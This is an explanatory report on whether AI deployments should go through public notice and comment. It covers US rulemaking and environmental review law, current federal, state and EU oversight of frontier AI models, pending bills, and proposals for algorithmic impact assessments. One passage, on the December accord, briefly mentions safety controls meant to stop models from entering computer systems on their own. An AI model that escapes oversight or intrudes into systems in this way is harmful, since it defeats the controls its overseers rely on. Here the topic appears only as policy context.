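# Public notice and comment before powerful AI systems are deployed

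## How notice and comment and environmental review work

Notice and comment is a procedure in which a public authority publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and must answer the significant ones before it decides. Federal agencies in the United States have made regulations this way since 1946. Since 1970 they have also had to study the environmental effects of projects they carry out, fund or permit, and for most of that time they have taken public comment on the studies. The question for AI is whether a developer or agency should similarly have to tell the public before deploying a powerful system, hear from the people it will affect, and answer them. Deployment here means any use of an AI system, whether in a company's own laboratory or in a welfare office. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of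 their time.

### Making a rule

Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the steps of notice and comment for U.S. agencies. An agency that wants to make a rule first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or the subjects and issues involved. Interested persons, in practice anyone, may then submit written data, views or arguments. The agency may also hold a hearing but usually doesn't have to. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but thirty to sixty days is common. The proposal, the evidence behind it, the comments and the agency's replies make up the docket, the public file of the decision. After considering the comments, the agency issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule ordinarily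 takes effect at least thirty days after publication.

That text requires an agency to consider the relevant material, but not to respond to it. Judges added the duty to respond, reasoning that an agency that ignores a serious objection has not explained its decision. The duty covers only significant comments, roughly those that would give the agency cause to change the rule if they were right. *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a closely divided decision reported in the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2024), concerned such a comment. The agency had written a plan to cut smog drifting from 23 states, and commenters had asked whether its limits would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. The Supreme Court thought the agency had probably not answered adequately, and put the plan on hold for the challengers during the lawsuit.

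People whom a rule injures can challenge it in court, where the usual test is whether the agency acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. The test is lenient: as the Supreme Court restated it in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway, judges ask whether the agency's action was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether they agree with it. If the agency fails the test, the ordinary remedy is to cancel the rule (vacatur), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). A court may instead send the decision back to the agency for correction and leave it in force meanwhile.

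Agencies take comments seriously largely because of this threat. A trade association or citizens' group that puts a good objection in the docket has also laid the ground for a lawsuit, so agencies write defensively. Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the example of a recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles. The revision changed a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments, and came with a "concise" statement that ran to 200 pages.

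Congress also wrote exceptions into section 553. The section does not apply at all to rules involving a military or foreign affairs function, or a matter relating to agency management, personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. Statements of policy and interpretations of existing law do not require notice either. An agency may skip notice for "good cause" if it finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest and publishes its reasons with the rule. Good cause can also excuse the thirty-day wait.

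The military and good-cause exceptions matter most for AI. An authority that regarded frontier models as a matter of national defence could plausibly use the military exception, and one that feared an imminent cyberattack could use the good-cause exception. The military exception covers any rule that involves a military function, whether or not there is a need for secrecy. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended narrowing it to matters that an executive order specifically requires the government to keep secret. Congress has not adopted ACUS's wording.

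Agencies that invoke good cause often issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once or within weeks. They collect comments after issuing it, then confirm or amend it. This is a weaker form of notice and comment because the agency is by then defending a rule it has already issued.

### Reviewing a project

Environmental review is based on the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA), which Congress last amended in July 2025. The Act applies to any "major Federal action". This includes the government's own projects and its decisions to fund or permit other people's, so a private mine or pipeline is covered when it needs a federal permit. A company that builds on its own land with its own money and needs no federal permission is not covered. The Congressional Research Service estimates that more than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to the Act.

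The depth of study depends on how much harm the agency expects:

- A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally to have no significant environmental effect. The agency checks for unusual circumstances and goes ahead. Most actions end here.
- An environmental assessment is a public document of at most 75 pages, for actions whose effects are probably minor or whose significance is unknown. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to study further.
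- An environmental impact statement is the full version, for actions with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. Congress has capped it at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, leaving out appendices.

An agency that must prepare a full statement publishes a notice of intent and asks the public for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies. This begins scoping, when the agency decides what to examine. The agency then writes the statement, which must cover the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing) and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. From 1978 to 2025, agencies generally published a draft, took comments on it, and issued a final statement with replies before making a decision.

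The railway in *Seven County* went through all of this. In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, for permission to build 88 miles of track from the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Board published a draft statement that October, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. In August 2021 it published a final statement of more than 3,600 pages, in which it identified harms including damage to wetlands, land use and recreation. That December the Board approved the line because it judged that the economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

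The National Environmental Policy Act requires a process but no particular result, unlike the Clean Air Act and other later environmental laws, which set substantive limits. An agency may find that a project will do serious damage and still permit it, provided that it has studied and reported the damage. The same is broadly true of notice and comment, where the agency doesn't have to give way however many people object. An AI law copied from either procedure would let a deployment go ahead over nearly unanimous objection, as long as someone had answered the objections.

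People have long disputed whether studying and reporting a project's environmental effects changes much. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) draws on a 1976 study of early impact statements to argue that the documents often became justifications for projects rather than a way to hold anyone accountable for the effects. The same study also credited public comment with opening up agencies that had been used to making decisions in private.

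### What changed in 2025

A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued over the railway. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, cancelled the approval. The Board had noted the extra oil drilling that the line would encourage in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast, but had not fully analysed them. The court thought these effects were foreseeable and that the Board should have studied them.

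In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0, with three justices agreeing only in the result. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the five-justice majority, told courts to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and depth of its review. He also limited the required study to the project at hand, so the Board did not have to examine drilling and refining, which were separate projects outside its authority. The Court added that a deficient statement need not invalidate an approval unless there is reason to believe that a fuller one might have led the agency to refuse. In October the D.C. Circuit (2025) sent the case back to the Board but this time did not cancel the approval.

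The ruling is a poor fit for AI because much of a general-purpose model's effect on the world comes through products that other companies build and uses that the developer neither chose nor foresaw. If a review law for AI borrowed NEPA's language and courts read it the same way, the reviewer might be able to ignore most of those effects. The drafters would have to cover downstream uses explicitly. The existing Act also doesn't cover models through the data centres that house them. A data centre's power line may need a federal permit, and so a review of the line, but after *Seven County* the agency would probably not have to study what the models trained in the building might later do.

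In the opinion's closing passage, which the law firm Rieders Travis reprinted in *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Kavanaugh also quoted an older case to the effect that Congress never meant NEPA to be a general forum for objections to policy, which belong in the political process. Some advocates of public comment on AI want such a forum, and for them environmental review is the wrong precedent.

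The regulations also changed in 2025. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the White House, had issued rules that bound every agency. These rules, rather than the Act, guaranteed the public a chance to comment on draft statements. In January 2025, after courts had begun to doubt the Council's authority, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order on which it had relied. In February the Council withdrew the rules through an interim final rule, effective that April. It said the exceptions in section 553 excused it from notice and comment, and took comments afterwards for thirty days. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final, with no changes in response to the comments. It reports 108,385 submissions, of which some 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were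 unique.

Agencies then wrote their own procedures. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond compared them in *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* (2025) and found that several had dropped the requirement to seek public comment on a draft. The Department of the Interior still provides for comments from other agencies and the applicant, but not from the public. Publishing a draft is now optional at many agencies, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

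Interior defended its position in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It pointed out that Congress has required public comment only at the notice of intent, when people who live on or near the land can supply facts that the agency lacks. It added that a mandatory second round might make it harder to meet the deadlines Congress set in 2023, which are two years for a full statement and one for an assessment. Interior's bureaus may still invite comment on drafts and often do, as they did for a timber project in Oregon and the rebuilding of a road in Yellowstone.

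Environmental review can now serve as a model for AI in two ways, so a proposal for "something like an environmental impact statement" is ambiguous unless it specifies when the public would comment. If the public commented at the notice of intent, before the developer had tested the system, outsiders could say what to test for. Outsiders commenting on a draft would have the test results and could say whether they justified deployment.

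### A rule, a licence and a private company

ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, an overview of the law, divides what agencies do into rulemaking and adjudication. A rule is, broadly, a statement of law or policy that will apply in future. Adjudication produces an order, which settles a particular matter, and Congress expressly classed licensing as adjudication. Congress defined a licence widely, to include any permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission".

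If a federal body had to approve each frontier model before its release, the approval would be a licence. The steps in section 553 would not apply to it unless Congress separately required them, whereas environmental review often applies to licences. Comment on each deployment would therefore resemble the review of a railway or a mine more than the making of a regulation, even though the proposals are usually called "notice and comment". Notice and comment in the strict sense would apply if an agency wrote binding standards for all frontier models, since those standards would be a rule.

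The distinction between rules and licences matters in practice. A rule binds many parties, often for decades, and they know things about their own businesses that the agency does not. The time spent on comments is spread over the life of the rule. By contrast, a single company releases a model and holds nearly all the relevant facts, and a newer model may replace that model within months. But a popular model can affect more people than most regulations do, and few of them had any part in the decision to release it. A model's short life is a reason to limit the time spent on comments, but it does not show that those people have nothing useful to say.

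A more basic gap is that both laws bind only federal agencies. A company that releases a model without needing anyone's permission triggers neither law, however large the effects. A legislature that wanted public comment on private releases would therefore have to require permission for a release and invite comment on that decision, or order the developer to run the procedure itself. The second option is less burdensome, but it lacks the enforcement that makes the American procedures effective. Agencies answer comments because a judge may cancel their decisions if they don't. A developer that gave only a perfunctory reply would face no such consequence unless the legislature also gave a court or regulator the power to judge the reply.

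AI systems also change after release, whereas a rule or a railway mostly stays as it was approved. Mehta and colleagues' main objection to borrowing the impact statement is that it is written once, before deployment, and describes a system that user feedback and later updates will alter. They propose that developers keep a running record of changes and effects. The difficulty for a comment procedure is deciding which changes require a new notice. Requiring one for every adjustment would make the procedure endless, but requiring none would let a developer put a modest system through comment and then improve it into a substantially different one.

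### What notice would mean for each kind of deployment

Developers usually release a model in stages rather than all at once, and the same duty to give notice would have quite different effects at each stage.

A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months, to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside knows about it. Notice would then chiefly mean disclosing that the system exists and what it is doing, since there is no launch to delay. The affected community, the people who bear a deployment's consequences whether or not they use the system, is hard to identify at this stage. If the concern is that someone will steal the model, or that it will speed up the development of more dangerous ones, the community is nearly everyone. Comments would have to address the developer's safeguards, because hardly anyone outside could have tried the model.

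A limited preview, in which selected partners get access first, is the closest match to a draft environmental impact statement, because evidence from real use exists while the decision on wider release is still open. The partners could put their findings in the docket. They would also know far more than the other commenters and would often have a commercial interest in the decision.

In a general release, the developer opens the model to the public, normally on its own servers. It can still restrict, retrain or withdraw the model, so comments that arrive after launch have some value, as they do under an interim final rule. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy and run its trained parameters, and the developer can't recall those copies in response to later comments. The case for delaying release to take comments first is therefore probably strongest for open-weight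 models. NEPA's requirement to list irreversible commitments is loosely similar, though it was written only for federal resources.

Public agencies also use AI on the people they serve. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact. Notice and comment seems well suited to such uses because the government is acting and the people affected can be identified, but the exceptions for agency management, benefits and contracts could cover many of them. An agency that buys software to screen benefit claims could at least argue that it owes the public no notice. Caputo proposes that when an update changes a system so much that it effectively amends the rule the system applies, the agency should have to follow the process required for an amendment. A new version of a fraud filter might qualify if it began rejecting claimants whom the old one had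 passed, even if the wording of the regulation stayed the same.

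## How AI releases are reviewed now, and what the public is told

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a company to tell the American public about a frontier model before releasing it, or to take comments on it. The government examines some models before release, under terms it hasn't published. California requires developers to publish certain documents when they release a model, New York will do so from January, and the European Union requires filings with a regulator. None of these arrangements gives the public a formal chance to comment on a particular model before its release.

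### The June order

Federal review is based mainly on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Most of the order is about cyber defence, and only section 3 concerns the release of models. The order gave a group of agencies sixty days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, roughly how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for model developers.

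The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Cyber capability is the only test, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but likely to put many people out of work would fall outside the framework. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but the order has no provision for telling anyone else.

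Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

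The order gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the limited preview, in which trusted partners receive it ahead of everyone else. These partners are outside organisations, such as power grid operators or banks. Press reports often wrongly describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the preview. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government access for only two days would still meet the order's wording. The order would allow a public comment period during the preview but does not call for one.

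Section 3(c), probably the part developers were most anxious to see, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government may still be able to stop a release, because section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies hold under other laws.

Section 5 also rules out any right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so someone who thought the NSA had reviewed a model carelessly could not sue under the order. The threat of a lawsuit, which makes agencies answer comments on their rules, is therefore missing here. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act probably doesn't require notice and comment for the framework either, because a voluntary framework binds nobody and looks more like a statement of policy than a rule. The NSA's part in it could also fall under the military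 exception.

Before the order, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements left out other frontier companies and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The order opens the arrangement to more companies and moves much of the work to the security agencies, but it doesn't make the process any more transparent to the public.

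The Congressional Research Service also lists ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The government may well learn much more about frontier models under the order than it did before, but the public would learn none of it.

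Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Some of the agencies that review a model are therefore also likely customers for it. Outside commenters tend to ask about this sort of interest, though it isn't necessarily a conflict, since a customer wants a secure product.

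### Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Federal policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls its cyber capabilities unprecedented. He writes that the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks, and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. After Mythos, senior officials began to talk and act differently, and the June order followed within two months.

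On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service, apparently referring to the same episode, writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that Congress consider how such a step affects companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme. The episode showed that the government could still use other powers to stop a model, although a developer reading section 3(c) in early June might have concluded that it had given up the power to do so.

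Export controls are also among the federal rules least subject to notice and comment. They are usually issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions under it from section 553 and from the ordinary route to judicial review. The Commerce Department sometimes asks for comments on export rules, usually after they take effect, but the statute doesn't require it to. The government can therefore restrict a model without notifying or consulting the people who use it. Developers can likewise release a model without consulting the people it may harm.

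OpenAI next opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners in a limited preview on 26 June. On 8 July the press reported that the government had cleared the model, although the process is voluntary and, according to the order, involves no preclearance. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. If they are right, the United States already has something close to licensing, but without an application that outsiders can read or a decision they can challenge.

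No law required the government to open a docket for GPT-5.6 or to give reasons for clearing it. Outsiders learned that a preview had begun and, twelve days later, that officials were apparently satisfied.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August but have not published it. Senators have since written a letter about it, and a coalition of outside groups has asked for it to be published. Outsiders have little more than the outline in the order. They would have to guess at the government's standard in order to comment on it, because they can't see where the NSA has set the threshold for a covered model or what the agencies do when they find a problem and the developer wants to go ahead anyway.

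### The accord and its auditors

In September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It contained four commitments and no dates. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. The task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

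*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which came on 3 December after the task force met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance.

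The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). They go beyond the June order by addressing what a model might do on its own as well as what a hacker might do with it. They could also apply to a model that a developer is still using only in-house.

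An external auditor is a real addition, since until now a company could decide how much outsiders saw. But the accord is voluntary, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also sets no deadline for publishing their findings, so the public would learn that an audit exists but perhaps nothing more. Each company picks and presumably pays its own auditor, which monitors safety for a committee of the company's board.

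The White House published the December commitments on one of its accounts on X. In the same statement, it repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Hashim and colleagues report that in the same week the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. Both can be right, because replacing encryption takes years and it makes sense to start early. But a bank customer would have had trouble telling from the two announcements how worried to be.

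### What states and the European Union require

State law requires developers to disclose more to the public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. This document describes how they assess and limit severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading example of such rules.

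SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish its safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must include the model's intended uses and restrictions, a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

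Under the words "before or when", a developer may publish the report at launch, and has commercial reasons to do so. The report then resembles a final environmental impact statement issued without a draft for the public to comment on. Readers can criticise the release, and their criticism may influence the next model, but the decision to release this one has already taken effect.

The California report must also give the public a way to contact the developer. This is the closest SB 53 comes to public comment on a model, but the developer doesn't have to publish or answer the messages it receives, and nobody reviews whether it took serious objections into account.

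California requires large developers to notify only the state about models they use internally. They must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

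New York's governor and legislature agreed to rewrite the state's RAISE Act along the lines of California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewrite dropped that prohibition, so neither state can block a release under its frontier law, though both can fine developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires.

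The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the June order. *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies a requirement for independent audits as the bill's main distinguishing feature. Audits would address a weakness in the other two laws, under which the public mostly has to trust the developer's description of its own model. An audit can establish whether a developer has followed its framework, but it is less suited to determining whether the framework deals with the risks that people affected by the model care about.

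Those risks may not appear in the documents at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals, notes that the California and New York laws define catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries or property damage that arise from a "single incident". In California the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that nudged thousands of employers towards biased hiring, or gradually eliminated the jobs in an occupation, could do great harm without any such incident, and the people affected would find little in a transparency report to comment on.

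The EU AI Act relies more on notifying a regulator. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets or will meet the threshold for "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. This is the earliest notice any of these laws requires, and it may reach the Commission well before the model is finished because a developer can predict how much computation training will use.

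Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Those that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a safety report on each model, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. Most of this information stays between the developer and the office. The public gets a list of the models with systemic risk, a summary of the material used to train each model and, where the code calls for it, a shortened version of the safety report.

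Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a risk. Other members of the public have no set procedure for commenting on a model, although some helped draft the code of practice that the office applies.

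### Three bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace the voluntary federal arrangement with a statute. The first serious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm also thought the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it worse than passing nothing.

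In July the two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a transparency report much like California's, due before or at deployment, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Large developers would also have had to tell an under secretary of commerce about catastrophic risks from their models, including models used internally. Independent verification organisations, companies licensed by the under secretary, would have assessed the largest developers.

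The public would not have seen those assessments. The July bill exempted assessment reports and supporting materials given to the under secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, reports that the Commerce Secretary could also have issued emergency orders suspending or restricting a model's use, even inside the company. The public would therefore have had the developer's own redacted account, but not the assessment most likely to lead to such an order.

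Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act early that month. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's publication requirements would remain in force.

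Of the three proposals, the revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under MONITOR, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for some of the unintended harm their models cause to other people.

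Hashim and colleagues mention no public comment period for individual models in any of the bills. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE outline, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention one either. In it, Beyer invites feedback on the bill itself, particularly from experts and safety leaders. Maloy says the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, but evaluators, not the public, would do the checking.

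Federal administrative law would fill part of the gap, but differently for each bill. SAFE's safety standards would be rules, so section 553 would normally apply. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI, but a regulator would need much of that time if it wrote the standards through notice and comment.

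MONITOR's approvals would be licences, which section 553 doesn't cover, so its sponsors would have to write any comment period for individual models into the bill. A federal licence might also require review under the National Environmental Policy Act, but that review would cover the model's effects on the environment, which are hardly anyone's reason for wanting MONITOR.

None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues name none for the other two. If the sponsors wanted to add a comment procedure, they could conveniently do so when they redraft the bills.

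The table compares the main arrangements for a single frontier model. The three bills appear as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who is told | When | May anyone comment? | Must anyone answer? | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No procedure | No | Not under the order, but export controls remain available |
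| September accord (voluntary) | The company's own auditor and board committee | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; board review by 31 January 2027 if possible | No procedure | No | No |
| California SB 53 | The public; the state for internal use and incidents | Before or at deployment; most incidents within 15 days | Only through the developer's contact channel | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public; a state office for incidents | Before or at deployment; incidents within 72 hours | No procedure | No | No |
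| EU AI Act | The Commission; the public gets a list and summaries | Within two weeks of knowing that the model meets the threshold | Complaints from companies that build on the model; alerts from a scientific panel | No duty to answer the public | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | A federal regulator and independent verifiers | As the regulator's evaluations require | None that Hashim and colleagues mention | None mentioned | Yes |
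| MONITOR Act (bill) | A federal regulator and independent verifiers | Before release | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes, release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | None mentioned for a single model | None mentioned | Yes |

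## The case for public comment on each deployment

The first arguments for taking public comment on each AI system were about government agencies. Agencies were using software to judge benefit claims, teachers and criminal defendants years before the current frontier models, and the people affected often found out afterwards or not at all. The proposals for agencies are more detailed than those for frontier models, but some of the arguments for them are weaker when a system has a billion users.

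### Algorithmic impact assessments

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) used environmental review as its main model. The researchers, writing for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, proposed that a public agency study an automated system's likely effects, publish the study and take comments before committing to the system. They conceded that environmental impact statements had by no means solved environmental problems, but credited them with informing the public and making agencies more sensitive to environmental values.

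The process would start before the agency signed a contract, when it could still negotiate changes or decline the system. It would apply no matter how the agency acquired the system, because some contentious tools never go through ordinary purchasing. Under a 2012 agreement, the data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its analytics platform, and because the platform was free, the arrangement was less visible to the city council. After a journalist revealed the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

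The agency would then publish four things: its definition of an "automated decision system", a description of each system it had or wanted, its own assessment of possible errors, bias and harm, and a plan for letting outside researchers examine the system once it was in use. The definition needs to be narrow enough that the agency doesn't have to assess its spell-checker, but broad enough that it can't leave out the software that assigns children to schools. Even an agency that thought it had no such systems would have to publish its definition, so that people could dispute it.

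The public would comment on these documents, either all at once or in stages. Anyone who thought the agency had hidden a system, accepted an overbroad claim of trade secrecy or done a poor assessment could then complain to an oversight body or a court. Reisman and colleagues wanted such a challenge to be able to block the use of a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". That is much stronger than the National Environmental Policy Act, which sets no limit on harm.

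The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with new rounds of comment and challenge. It could file a minimal update if little had changed. Two years is reasonable for a benefits system but too long for a frontier model.

Reisman and colleagues expected vendors to claim trade secrecy, but argued that a system's existence, its purpose and the agency's own assessment were unlikely to be trade secrets. They said agencies should make vendors waive secrecy over testing and validation. They also worried that outside review would become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and suggested that governments pay for an independent oversight office to support it.

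### Green's two stages

Many governments allow an agency to use an algorithm if a person oversees its decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policy documents and argued that the safeguard doesn't work, because most research finds that people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Having an overseer can also make a bad system look acceptable, and the overseer can take the blame when it fails. Green would instead scrutinize the decision to adopt the algorithm.

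In the first stage of this proposal, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. The agency has to show that the use doesn't violate fundamental rights and that the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests suited to the stakes. It also has to consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment, because the case for automating a decision weakens as that dependence grows. If the agency intends a person to oversee the results, it needs experimental evidence that people can do so. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm.

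Green's example for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants a surveillance technology must explain it in a public report, which the city council discusses at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend notice and comment to algorithms.

The two versions offer quite different protection. The Cambridge council can refuse, and its members are accountable to voters. In notice and comment, the agency that wants the algorithm also makes the final decision, so the public has a right to a reasoned answer but no power of approval.

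### Policy written in code

An older argument is that agencies already owe the public a comment period for many of these systems but have been skipping it. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) observed that programmers inevitably change a rule when they turn it into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts can't review the changes. The code then determines the outcome of each person's claim, even where it differs from the published rule. In effect, the programmer has made a new rule without notice and comment.

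*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes Colorado's benefits system, which applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment. The system cut off breast cancer patients from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because of income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It also denied food stamps to people with drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law.

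Arkansas is a fuller test of the argument. Until 2016, nurses there interviewed disabled Medicaid recipients, completed a 286-question survey and set each recipient's weekly hours of home care. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm. The residents who sued had lost 43% of their care on average. One amputee lost hours because the system recorded no foot problems.

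A state judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm because it had not followed the state's rulemaking procedures. The department had gone through a rulemaking, but it hadn't explained that software would replace people. It then tried to avoid the order with an emergency rule, and the judge held it in contempt. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) lists violations of notice-and-comment requirements among the legal grounds on which disabled people can challenge such systems.

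An honest notice would probably have prevented some of the harm. A nurse or an amputee who read how the system classified foot problems could have seen at once that it was absurd. Other errors were much harder to find. Kevin De Liban, the residents' lawyer, compared the code and its handbook with the cases of more than 150 people. A mistake in one client's case emerged only when the algorithm's author worked through it by hand under cross-examination. Commenters with thirty days and a summary would almost certainly have missed that mistake.

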